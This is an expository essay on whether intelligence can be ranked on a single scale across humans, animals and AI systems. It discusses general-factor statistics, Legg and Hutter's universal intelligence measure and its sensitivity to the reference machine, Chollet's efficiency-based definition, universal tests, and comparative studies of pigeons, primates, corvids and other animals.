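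How much one number captures also depends on how the testers group the tasks. *General capability* reports a positive manifold among AI models too. For one set of AI systems, *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) found that the first component captured 67.1% of the variation across whole benchmarks but only 32.0% across single tasks. Averaging many tasks into a benchmark cancels out much of what is peculiar to each. If single tasks all correlate at 0.3, for example, two averages of ten tasks each will correlate at about 0.81. So performance can be very uneven from one task to the next even when the figure for benchmarks is high.

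A strong general factor does not prove that the tests share a single cause. Suppose memory, speed and vocabulary are independent abilities, and three tests each draw equally on a different pair of them. Any two tests then have one ability in common, so they correlate at 0.5, and the first component captures two thirds of the variation, even though no ability is used in all three tests. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this kind of argument against Spearman in 1916. Abilities might also correlate because they help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more from science books, or because good health and schooling improve all of them.

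The New Atlantis calls the belief that intelligence is one unified thing a "false reification", but grants that people who are good at some cognitive tasks tend to be good at others. These views are compatible, because someone can use a single score without believing that it measures a single thing in the head. A cost-of-living index, for example, is useful even though it combines the prices of many different things. *General capability* adds that the gaps between IQ scores, like their ratios, are set by convention, because the makers of traditional tests turn people's ranks into points on a bell curve.

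The reason human test scores correlate matters when somebody applies a single intelligence score to a new kind of being. If one underlying capacity produced all the human scores, and a machine or an octopus had the same capacity, a few tests might show how much of it each one had. If the correlations come from overlapping skills, schooling and health, they may not hold in a being with a different history, and researchers have to check for them again in each species and in AI. For example, any weighting of the two abilities ranks the three people with the profiles (4, 4), (5, 5) and (6, 6) in the same order, so their scores can't show which weighting to use. System A, with (9, 2), leads all three on one ability and trails them on the other, so its rank among them depends entirely on the weights.

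## Attempts to define one scale of intelligence for every agent

A scale meant for people, octopuses and machines needs weights that do not come from one species or one purpose. The most ambitious attempt to find them draws on the theory of computation, the study of what any possible computer can do.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began with an informal definition much like the working definition of intelligence, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

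Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. It answers each action with an observation and a reward, and a computer must be able to simulate it.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. No environment may pay more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
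- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ means adding up the results for all computable environments, and Υ(π) is the agent's score.

V is an expected total because environments may involve chance. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one head wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

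Equal weights are impossible, because there are infinitely many environments and the weights must have a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. An answer of 58 would be marked wrong on an IQ test, although the four numbers don't rule it out. Legg and Hutter's weights likewise favour agents that expect simple patterns.

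Suppose only three environments exist, and the agent chooses "up" or "down" in each round. In Alternation, the agent gets a reward when its action differs from the previous one, and in Repetition, when its action is the same. In both, the reward available is 1/2 for the second action, 1/4 for the third and so on, so the maximum total is 1. The third environment is a playground slide. "Down" means resting at the bottom, which gives a reward of 1/32 in the first round, 1/64 in the second and so on. "Up" means climbing, which gives no reward, but in the next round the agent slides down regardless of its choice and gets 16 times the reward for resting in that round.

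Three agents enter these environments. The alternator plays up, down, up, down for ever. The repeater always plays down. The learner starts with up and down, carries on alternating if the second action pays, and otherwise plays down from then on. With invented program lengths, their expected rewards are:

| Environment | Program length | Weight | Alternator | Repeater | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
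| Alternation | 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Repetition | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Slide | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/3 | 1/16 | 1/3 |

The learner's score is 1/4 × 1 + 1/16 × 1/2 + 1/32 × 1/3, or about 0.29. The alternator scores about 0.26 and the repeater about 0.06.

When the full set of environments is used, each complex environment has little weight. An environment that takes 30 more bits to describe than another has about a billionth of its weight. Deep Blue would get a very low score because it plays only chess. Legg and Hutter point out that a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have paid off would score higher. They also suggest that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, because so much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

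AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment, so practical tests need a substitute. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes weights that favour environments a computer can run quickly. Legg and Veness built a prototype that samples environments at random, described in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

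### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. On a second machine, with a built-in instruction for checking whether two actions are the same, Repetition might take 2 bits and Alternation 4. The agents behave exactly as before, but their scores change:

| Agent | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Alternator | 0.26 | 0.07 |
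| Repeater | 0.06 | 0.25 |

The repeater, which never learns anything, now comes first.

There is a limit to such changes. Each machine can run a program that imitates the other, so program lengths on the two machines never differ by more than a fixed number of bits. This makes K a fairly stable measure of very complex things, since 10 bits in a million hardly matter. The score gets much less protection, because 10 bits change a weight by a factor of about 1,000. Legg and Hutter admitted that a change of machine can change the ranking. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided that the machines are simple. (A few lines later, they nevertheless list the measure as free of subjective criteria.)

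Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any margin ε, however small, an AIXI built for one reference machine scores at most ε on some other machine, while the best agent there scores at least 1 − ε. The second machine gives almost all the weight to an environment that gives no reward, ever, if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and full reward forever if it starts with any other. The proof depends only on AIXI's first action, so it works against any agent that always starts with the same action.

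A similar construction can give a useless agent a nearly perfect score. For any agent that a computer could run, we can give most of the weight to an environment that cuts off all rewards as soon as anyone departs from what that agent would do. The agent then scores within ε of the maximum, even if it does nothing at all. If only a fixed number of rounds count, one machine can give every agent the same score. Its environments swap the agent's buttons in some rounds and not in others, with equal weight on every pattern of swaps, so no sequence of actions does better than any other.

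Weights don't matter when one profile dominates another, but Leike and Hutter also proved that every agent is Pareto optimal over the set of all computable environments, which means that no other agent dominates it. In the toy case, the learner dominates the alternator because it does better in Repetition and equally well elsewhere. That changes if we add an environment that gives no reward for the second action and afterwards rewards only alternating. The alternator scores 1/2 there, and the learner scores 0 because it has given up alternating. If two agents ever act differently in the same situation, someone can design an environment like this to favour either one.

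So dominance is useful only over a limited list of environments or abilities that someone has to choose. A major-league centre fielder beats Ed Felten at every skill that baseball requires, but would lose to him in a game that rewarded playing exactly as Felten does.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. The theorems do not show that sensible machines would disagree about a flexible learner and a chess program. They show that "sensible" needs a definition, and several people have tried to supply one:

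- *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) takes up a suggestion of Legg and Hutter's, which is to use the machine with the fewest internal states. But a machine can often manage with fewer states if it uses more symbols, so somebody has to decide how to count.
- Markus Müller tried in 2010 to let the machines settle it among themselves, by giving each one a probability based on how briefly other machines can imitate it. The calculation has no stable solution.
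- One could insist that the chosen machine and a standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Some of their rigged machines also need as few as 10 extra bits to imitate an ordinary one.
- *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, mentions a symmetric choice of weights that gives an agent acting at random a score of exactly 1/2. In 2021 Samuel Alexander and Hutter developed a related idea for environments with punishments as well as rewards. On a suitably symmetric machine, any agent that ignores its rewards scores zero, halfway between the best and the worst.

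The symmetric machines are the most useful of these repairs because, with them, an agent that does nothing cannot rank first unless every agent ties. But many machines are symmetric, and they can still produce different rankings of agents that respond to rewards.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Universal intelligence gives an agent that has learned a game no more credit than one whose programmer wrote in all the right moves. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well an agent performs. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this view misses what intelligence is, because a developer can produce skill at almost any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His example is OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. Once the public could play against it,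 people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks. Leaving aside an average over different courses of training, each task in the scope contributes:

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Prior knowledge is the share of the solution's information that the system had before training. Experience is the relevant new information that it received during training. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the solution goes beyond what is needed to fit the training examples. Suppose a system has to label numbers, and learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The rule "true if above zero" fits both examples but fails if −0.1 is also "true". A system that stored the examples and copied the label of the nearest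 one would label −0.1 correctly.

Suppose systems X and Y both reach the required skill, which counts as 1, on two tasks. The first task has a generalisation difficulty of 0.4. X's prior knowledge and experience total 0.5 and Y's total 0.8, so dividing the difficulty by these totals gives X a score of 0.8 and Y a score of 0.5. On the second task, X scores 0.3 and Y scores 0.5. If the tasks have equal value, X has the higher average, 0.55 to 0.5. If the second task has twice the value of the first, its scores double and Y has the higher average, 0.75 to 0.7.

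Chollet calls the value of a task subjective and recommends assigning a value of zero to tasks irrelevant to human life when measuring human-like intelligence. His formula also measures information by the length of programs on a fixed reference machine, so its results too depend on which machine is chosen.

The definition helps predict how a system will cope with a task its makers did not foresee. It is less suited to the argument about control, because a machine that learned to plan and persuade very inefficiently, from an enormous amount of text, would be just as hard to outmanoeuvre as one that learned the same skills in an afternoon.

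### Whether the scope has to be human

Chollet argues that researchers need a human frame of reference, and he starts by comparing intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well would probably tend to swim and throw well too, so a set of sports tests would yield a general factor. Yet even the fittest person could not survive on Venus. Chollet thinks the human mind is specialised in the same way. People can quickly find a nearly shortest route through a few points on a map, but when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They are good at fitting shapes together in two dimensions, worse at it in three and unable to do it in four.

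He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. For every problem on which one method beats another, there is an opposite problem on which it loses. Legg and Hutter reply that they weight problems unequally. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, adds that it is unrealistic to suppose that a problem and its opposite are equally likely, since real problems come from physical laws and living creatures, not at random. Both replies are correct, but they also confirm that one agent can outrank another overall only because some problems count for more.

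Chollet concludes from this that any measure of intelligence needs a scope, and that tasks relevant to humans are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present. He writes that a human frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary".

Chollet is right that a measure needs a scope, but it doesn't follow that the scope must be human. Biologists can test whether a chickadee finds the seeds it hid, which is a scope that suits chickadees. Chollet could answer that humans still choose and interpret the test, but in that sense a human frame means only that humans are doing the science. His argument is stronger as practical advice to people who want to build human-like AI. To make comparisons with people fair, he recommends tests that rely only on knowledge humans seem to have from birth, about objects, agents, small numbers and space. He built the ARC test, a set of puzzles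 with coloured grids, on this principle.

### Tests for any animal or machine

In *On the universality of cognitive tests*, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013) argue for tests that suit any subject, including animals, plants, machines and groups. They call the wider field universal psychometrics. They want such tests partly because human tests can give absurd results when machines take them. In 2003, Dowe and Sanghi wrote a small program that did fairly well on many IQ tests but could do nothing else.

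Their method separates a task from its interface, the means by which a subject receives the task and responds to it. People assumed that Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome, was in a vegetative state until they realised that she could spell out words by blinking. She would have scored zero on an ordinary spoken or written exam. The timing of a test also matters. A chimpanzee called Ayumu can take in the positions of nine numerals on a screen in 60 milliseconds, while many people struggle to catch even one. Plants respond so slowly that a short test would record no response.

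A universal test keeps the task the same for everyone and adapts the interface to the subject, without adding or hiding any information about the task. The subject's score is the best it achieves with any interface, given as much time as it needs. This seems the fairest rule available, but it makes low scores hard to interpret. If an octopus fails, it may lack the ability, or nobody may have found the right interface yet. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo admit that a tester can never be sure which explanation is correct.

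They would also base a task's difficulty on the task itself, not on how many people fail it. Hernández-Orallo's earlier C-test does this with series of letters. The series a, d, g, j (next comes m) has a complexity of 9, and a, a, z, c, y, e, x (next comes g) has a complexity of 12. His measure can be computed because it accounts for a program's running time as well as its length.

When researchers gave a prototype universal test to humans and some simple learning programs, the humans did not clearly outscore the programs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo concluded that the prototype did not measure intelligence properly, partly because its patterns were too simple and it left out social behaviour. It is reasonable to check a new instrument against clear cases, as early thermometer makers must have checked that boiling water read hotter than ice. But if testers revise the tasks until humans beat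 simple programs, their higher scores are no longer independent evidence that humans are more intelligent, and human judgement has helped decide how the tasks are weighted.

Hernández-Orallo lists ways to combine results without weights, such as judging each system by its worst result. In the toy case, the worst result is 1/3 for the learner and 0 for both the repeater and the alternator, so the learner ranks first whichever reference machine is used. But this rule depends heavily on the list of tasks. A single environment that never gives any reward would reduce every agent's worst result to zero, and the set of all computable environments includes one.

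### Generality instead of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* against evaluating language models by intelligence. They compared rankings and found that users do not always prefer the models with higher scores on the ARC puzzles. In their view, people who rate models by intelligence make three assumptions. They keep the assumption that a good system should handle many tasks, but drop the assumptions that some fixed set of tasks can represent all the rest and that a single hidden capacity produces success.

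In one illustration, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. The first works on all three sports, and the robot learns to play them all. The second treats handball and badminton as the essential ones, so the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and finds no single quantity that covers the conflicting demands of the three games.

Dhar and colleagues define generality as a system's average performance over tasks drawn from a distribution Q, which gives the probability of each task. This avoids assuming a hidden capacity, but Q is still a set of weights on the tasks. A robot that excels at handball and badminton but is poor at polo may score higher or lower than an all-rounder, depending on how often polo comes up.

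Dhar and colleagues require only a "diverse and representative sample of tasks". A company can apply this requirement by counting what its customers ask for, but nobody knows what would be representative for both an octopus and a language model. Dhar and colleagues also prove that testing on n independent tasks cuts the error in the estimated average by a factor of about √n. This helps a tester measure the average for a given Q, but not choose Q.

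They add a second measure because two systems with the same average can fail in different places, one on easy tasks and the other on hard ones. They measure how widely a system's successes spread over levels of difficulty, and treat a narrow spread as a sign of generality. Oddly, their formula rates a system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 and none beyond as about 32 times less general than one that solves every task up to difficulty 1 and none beyond. The measure might help to compare systems of similar ability, but it cannot replace intelligence as a scale for every agent.

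None of these proposals removes the need to choose weights, or at least a list of tasks. The choice is easiest to miss in universal intelligence, because the reference machine looks like a technical detail. Researchers can work out how far the weights would have to move to reverse a ranking. In the toy case without the slide, the learner beats the repeater unless Repetition has more than twice the weight of Alternation, which means its program is more than one bit shorter. Because a two-bit difference in program length can reverse this ranking, the learner's lead means very little. If reversing it took a difference of 50 bits, people could accept the ranking without first agreeing on a reference machine.

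## Whether animals can be ranked by intelligence

Psychologists were ranking animals by intelligence long before anyone tried to define a scale for every possible agent. They had no agreed list of tasks, and many of them based their rankings on a much older picture of nature.

### The ladder and the tree

Aristotle wrote in the fourth century BC that nature passes gradually from lifeless things to plants, and from plants to animals. In his account, plants can feed and grow, animals can also perceive, and only humans can reason. He ranked animals partly by how complete their young are at birth, which put mammals above birds and reptiles, and insects near the bottom. Medieval Christian writers extended this ranking upwards through the angels to God. They held that each kind had a fixed place in it and that none turned into another.

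Charles Darwin replaced the fixed places with descent from common ancestors, and he once reminded himself in the margin of a book never to use the words "higher" and "lower". But in *The Descent of Man* (1871) he still wrote of "higher animals", and argued that the difference between their minds and ours, though great, is "one of degree and not of kind". *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025) points out that Darwin was discussing other minds by their likeness to ours. His follower George Romanes went further in 1883 with a chart that matched each group of animals to a human infant of a certain age, placing dogs and great apes at 15 months, birds at eight months and reptiles at four.

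In 1969 the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell blamed their field's lack of a theory on the idea that species form a ladder from lower to higher. Researchers would test a fish, a pigeon, a rat, a cat and a monkey, and treat the results as stages in the evolution of intelligence. But these are all living species, and none is the ancestor of another. The lines that led to pigeons and monkeys separated more than 300 million years ago and have both evolved since, so a pigeon's abilities don't show what a monkey's ancestors could do. An evolutionary tree shows how closely species are related, but it does not rank them.

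This objection rules out reading a ranking as evolutionary history, but it doesn't rule out ranking altogether. Zoologists can list living animals by weight even though their evolutionary relationships form a tree. The tree also helps researchers choose which animals to compare. *In what sense are dogs special?* (Lea and Osthaus, 2018) compares dogs with other members of the order Carnivora, other animals that hunt in groups, and other domestic animals, and concludes that dogs are about as clever as one would expect of an animal in all three groups.

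### Macphail's null hypothesis

In the 1980s the British psychologist Euan Macphail reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intelligence among non-human vertebrates. He called this the null hypothesis. It covered both qualitative differences, where one species has a mental mechanism that another lacks, and quantitative ones, where both species have the mechanism but one uses it more efficiently, for instance by learning faster. He made an exception for humans because he thought only they have a built-in capacity for language.

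Species get different scores on tests. Macphail attributed this to contextual variables, which are features of a test that affect the score without being the ability tested. He took the idea from the psychologist M. E. Bitterman, who in 1965 discussed why fish did not improve at a task in which the rewarded choice keeps switching. Perhaps they could not learn to do it, but perhaps they were not hungry enough, did not care for the food, or had trouble with the signals or the movements.

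A matching task illustrates Macphail's reasoning. An animal sees a sample, such as a circle, and touches it. Two more shapes then appear, one on each side, and the animal gets food for touching the one that matches. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe three ways to succeed. The animal can memorise every arrangement of the three shapes and which side to choose for each. It can learn a separate rule for each sample, such as "after a circle, choose the circle". Or it can learn to choose whatever matches. To find out which it has done, researchers switch to something completely different, such as red and green lights. An animal that has learned the general rule should keep choosing correctly with almost no interruption, but one that has memorised arrangements will have to learn the task again.

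Monkeys could still do the task with new stimuli. In early experiments pigeons mostly could not, which looked like a gap in their abilities. In 1997 Anthony Wright varied how many times pigeons had to peck the sample before the other two shapes appeared. Birds that had to peck it 20 times did as well with new stimuli as with old ones, while birds that had to peck it once or not at all failed with new ones. When no pecks are needed, all three shapes appear together, and the bird has no cue that the middle one is the sample.

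Colombo's group later found that even 20 pecks were not enough for pigeons trained on only two stimuli. Two stimuli can appear in just four arrangements, which a pigeon can memorise. Three stimuli give 12 arrangements, which makes the general rule easier to learn. Pigeons trained with 20 pecks and three stimuli matched monkeys that had needed only one peck and two stimuli. Like the monkeys, the pigeons failed when both new stimuli were shapes.

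The case is impressive, but the method is biased towards finding no difference. Researchers changed the test until the pigeons caught up and then stopped, and a comparison run that way can only end in a tie. Macphail saw the problem and admitted that nobody can rule out every contextual variable without a finite list of them. Most of the researchers who commented on his work in 1987 were unconvinced, and two called his hypothesis "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition".

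Equal scores do not prove that two species solve a task in the same way either. Suppose an animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, and then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. Pigeons, rats, monkeys and chimpanzees all tend to choose B, as if they had put the five items in order. Colombo and Scarf describe a model that produces this result without any such order. A third of the time, the animal treats the new pair as B and C, and chooses B. Another third of the time, it treats the pair as C and D, and avoids D, so it again chooses B. The rest of the time it guesses, which brings the probability of choosing B to 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/6, or 83%. This is close to what animals do in many experiments. So one species might choose B by reasoning and another by habit. However, Colombo and Scarf say there is virtually no evidence that pigeons and monkeys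 solve such tasks in different ways.

### The evidence from birds

In 2020 and 2021 a psychology journal published a collection of papers re-examining Macphail's null hypothesis. The collection's editorial, *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021), reports that nearly all the papers supported his view that vertebrates do not differ qualitatively in intelligence, while most rejected his view that they do not differ quantitatively. The agreement on qualitative differences was weaker than this suggests. The editorial cites *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* as support, but in that paper Bastos and Taylor (2020) wrote that it is unclear whether anyone has tested the question well enough to decide it.

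Bastos and Taylor argue that contextual variables cannot explain the results from birds. It is harder to design a fair test for two distantly related species than for two close relatives, because their senses and habits differ more. If unfair tests were the whole explanation, scores should differ more as species become more distantly related. But on several tasks great apes and parrots do equally well, often along with the crow family, while closer relatives of each fail:

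| Task | Succeed | Fail, or have not clearly succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Find food that moved out of sight inside a container | Great apes, crow family, parrots | Lemurs, ring doves, several other mammals |
| Find food under one of two cups after the cups change places | Apes and some other primates, parrots | Cats, dogs, wolves, pigs, goats, dolphins, bears |
| Choose the second cup after seeing that the first is empty | Apes, some capuchin monkeys, crow family, parrots | Squirrel monkeys, rats, hamsters, tree shrews |
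| Choose a hidden item from the jar with the better proportion of rewards | Great apes, kea (a New Zealand parrot) | Capuchin monkeys |

(In the last task, the capuchins seem to avoid whichever jar holds more of the worthless items, even if it also holds far more of the good ones.)

For some of these failures, an easier version of the test helps rule out other explanations. Lemurs and ring doves can find food after watching someone hide it, so they evidently notice it, want it and can reach it. They fail only when the food is moved inside a container. Bastos and Taylor call an easier test like this a baseline task and recommend giving one before the real test.

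Similar preparation can also show that a low score was misleading. In 2014 Evan MacLean and colleagues published results for 36 species on two tests of self-control. In one, an experimenter puts food in the same place several times and then visibly puts it in another, and the animal has to resist going back to the first. New Caledonian crows did badly on this task in a later experiment because they had trouble following human hands. After practice at following them, the crows did about as well as great apes.

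Macphail's defenders could still say that nobody has tested ring doves as thoroughly as pigeons. Researchers took decades to find the conditions under which pigeons would match new stimuli, so a few failures by doves do not show that doves would fail under all conditions. The case for a real difference between species is strongest where researchers have tested many species on several versions of the same task.

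Colombo and Scarf defend Macphail on qualitative differences but accept quantitative ones. They argue that animals differ in intelligence mainly in how much a tester has to adjust the conditions before they succeed. This fits the working definition of intelligence well, because a monkey that can match shapes under most conditions succeeds in more environments than a pigeon that needs 20 pecks and three stimuli. But people designed those conditions, and monkeys see and handle objects much as people do. Even apes' success can depend on such details. When apes had to get food out of a tube without letting it drop into a trap, they did far better if they could pull the food towards them instead of having to push it away.

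### A common scale for primates

Another way to deal with contextual variables is to compare animals with similar eyes and hands on many tasks. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, did this for nonhuman primates. They collected published studies of nine types of problem, such as moving food along a bent wire, picking the odd one out of three objects, and remembering where food was. The studies provided 30 rankings that together covered 24 genera (groups of closely related species). In one memory study, two chimpanzees chose the right container 90% of the time after seeing food hidden in ten rooms, while two macaques did so 80% of the time with five rooms.

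Their statistical model treats a genus's performance on a test as the sum of a general level that stays the same on every test, a bonus or penalty for that type of problem, and random error. If primate minds were collections of unrelated skills, the bonuses and penalties should be large, but none was statistically significant. The general level alone gave the right order in 194 of 229 comparisons between two genera (85%), and the great apes ranked above every other group.

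This is good evidence for a common scale among primates, but it is weaker than it looks. Deaner and colleagues used only tests on which at least some genera had differed, and they fitted the model to the same comparisons it then predicted. Some genera were represented by very few animals. One memory study included only one orangutan, one gorilla and one chimpanzee. An advantage that has little to do with intelligence, such as patience with human testers, might also help great apes on all nine types of problem.

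Still, great apes outperform lemurs on nearly every task, so their higher rank hardly depends on how the tasks are weighted. But macaques beat all three genera of great apes in one learning procedure. Deaner and colleagues themselves call the idea of ranking species on a single dimension "flawed", because a species can be better overall and still lack some of another's special abilities.

Observations of wild animals also suggest that some species are more intelligent in general than others. Biologists have counted published reports of innovation, tool use, deception and social learning for hundreds of species of birds and primates. *Taxonomic counts of cognition in the wild* (2010) reports that groups of species with more reports of one of these behaviors tend to have more reports of the others. *A Modular Mind?* describes contrary evidence. Schmitt and colleagues gave long-tailed macaques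 and olive baboons the same wide range of tasks, and the two species differed only in particular areas. But both are Old World monkeys, so any general gap between them may be too small to detect.

### Clever individuals and clever species

Researchers have also looked for a general factor, g, among individuals of the same species. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed this work in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017) and judged it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They think animal minds mix general ability with specialised skills, and that the two are easy to confuse. A skill an animal learns with effort can become quick and automatic, as algebra does for people who practise it, and may then look like an instinct. To tell them apart, they suggest checking how much the skill varies within a species. Young cats in general respond to small moving objects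 with hunting movements, but only chimpanzees from tool-using communities automatically treat a stick as a possible tool.

Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, report a general factor in pigeons. Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, list laboratory mice, Australian magpies, bowerbirds and a New Zealand robin among the animals in which others have found one. They also list Indian mynas and Florida scrub jays as exceptions, since birds that quickly learned which choice brought a reward tended to be slower to adjust when the reward moved.

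Animals' scores on different cognitive tests are mostly weakly correlated. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 of these correlations and found an average of about 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.29. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, reports that 26 of 45 correlations from three earlier experiments were below 0.25.

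Weak correlations can still produce a large first component. If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.19, the first component captures (1 + 4 × 0.19)/5, or 35%, of the variation. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* gives around 40% as typical for g, which is not much higher. Small samples inflate the first component further. Five unrelated tests should give a first component of 20%, but with only 20 animals, accidental correlations will typically raise it to about a third. It therefore also matters whether all the tests contribute to the component in the same direction, which happens by accident only one time in 16 with five unrelated tests.

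It is also unclear what the factor represents. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* reports a common factor in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until other evidence supports it. Animals might score well on many tests because they form associations quickly, while people score well because they look for rules. In that case, g would exist in both but would not be the same ability.

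Even a strong general factor (g) within every species would not produce a ranking of species. As *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains, g is a feature of a population, not an individual. If three pigeons score (2, 7), (3, 8) and (4, 9) on two tests, and three rats score (7, 2), (8, 3) and (9, 4), the two scores rise together perfectly within each species. But the averages are (3, 8) for the pigeons and (8, 3) for the rats, so neither species is ahead on both tests. Conversely, if one species scores (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) and another scores (7, 9), (8, 8) and (9, 7), the second is far ahead on both tests, although within each species the animals that do better on one test do worse on the other.

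### When the supposedly lower animal wins

Some tests reverse the old ranking that put birds below monkeys and monkeys below people. Clark's nutcracker, a North American member of the crow family, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn and lives on them through the winter. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) reports that it can remember more than 100 hiding places after several months, far more than an average person could. In 1992 Russell Balda and Alan Kamil found that nutcrackers were still better than chance at finding their seeds about nine months after hiding them. Great tits can remember where they saw marsh tits hide food, and steal it later.

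This advantage is narrow. Bastos and Taylor describe a comparison in which food-storing members of the crow family did better than non-storing ones on a task about places, but only as well on a task about colours. Hunger or general confusion about testing should have affected both tasks, so the result is hard to attribute to contextual variables. The nutcracker's record also does not mean that people have worse spatial memory of every kind. Trainee taxi drivers in London learn some 25,000 streets, although it takes them years.

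Pigeons have beaten people at a version of the Monty Hall problem. A prize is behind one of three doors. The player chooses a door, the host opens another that has no prize behind it, and the player can then stay or switch. Switching wins two times in three, because the first choice is right only one time in three. With practice, pigeons switched nearly every time. People tended towards probability matching, which here means switching about two thirds of the time. That strategy wins 56% of games (2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3), compared with 67% for always switching. Bräuer and colleagues suggest that people keep searching for a pattern that would let them win every time. This game has no such pattern, but people, unlike pigeons, can also work out the best strategy on paper.

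The best-known case is Ayumu, a young chimpanzee. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University showed Ayumu and a group of university students five numerals scattered across a screen, then covered the numerals with white squares. Ayumu and the students had to touch the squares in numerical order. When the numerals stayed visible for 650 milliseconds, both succeeded about 80% of the time. At 210 milliseconds, which leaves little time to move the eyes, Ayumu still succeeded about 80% of the time, but the students succeeded about 40% of the time.

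But Ayumu had practiced for a long time with numerals on a screen, and the students had not. In 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice. A year later Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students who did substantially better than Ayumu. Practice was a contextual variable that this time had put the humans at a disadvantage. Ayumu's performance remains remarkable for a chimpanzee (his mother, Ai, did worse), but it is no longer good evidence that chimpanzees have better memories than people.

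Bräuer and colleagues conclude from many such cases that there is not "one cognition". Dogs are outstanding at following human gestures, but wolves are better at using physical clues to find hidden food. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools, yet they do not seem to understand how a partner can help them. These examples are compatible with the results for primates. Uneven abilities matter most when two species have similar general levels, as dogs and wolves seem to. Lemurs may have special skills too, but their general level on the tasks researchers have used is far below that of great apes.

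### Whether thinking can be separated from the body

Macphail and most of his critics agreed that an animal's senses and limbs interfere with measuring its intelligence, so a good test should correct for them. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, think this is a mistake. Visual signals spread throughout a primate's cortex, including regions that help with memory and number, so they doubt that anyone can separate seeing from thinking. They argue that thinking evolved as part of guiding a particular body through its surroundings.

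One example is a study of three monkey species by Elias Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues. A researcher pretended to move food from one hand to the other, using a conjuring trick in which the thumb seems to grip the food. The trick fooled capuchins 81% of the time and squirrel monkeys 93%, but it fooled marmosets, which do not have opposable thumbs, only 6%. A monkey's expectations about what a hand will do seem to depend partly on its own hands.

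Human infants also often fail the task that gave the crows trouble. After finding a toy in one place several times, they reach there again even though they have just watched someone hide it elsewhere. But an infant who fails while sitting may pass while standing or while wearing weights on the arms. These changes should make no difference if the test measured only whether the infant had a stable idea of the hidden toy.

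Octopuses are even harder to fit into the usual framework. Most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms, which can taste what they touch, and a severed arm keeps exploring. Barton and Barrett complain that researchers nevertheless look for human abilities in octopuses, such as understanding what others think. They see the ladder of nature in this habit and in how researchers call crows "feathered apes" but never call humans wingless crows.

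Leadbeater and Thornton also want to study each species, including its senses, as the product of its own evolutionary history. They describe research on *Heliconius* butterflies, which remember long routes between flowers. These butterflies have better long-term memory than their relatives for things they see but not for smells, a difference that a single memory score would hide.

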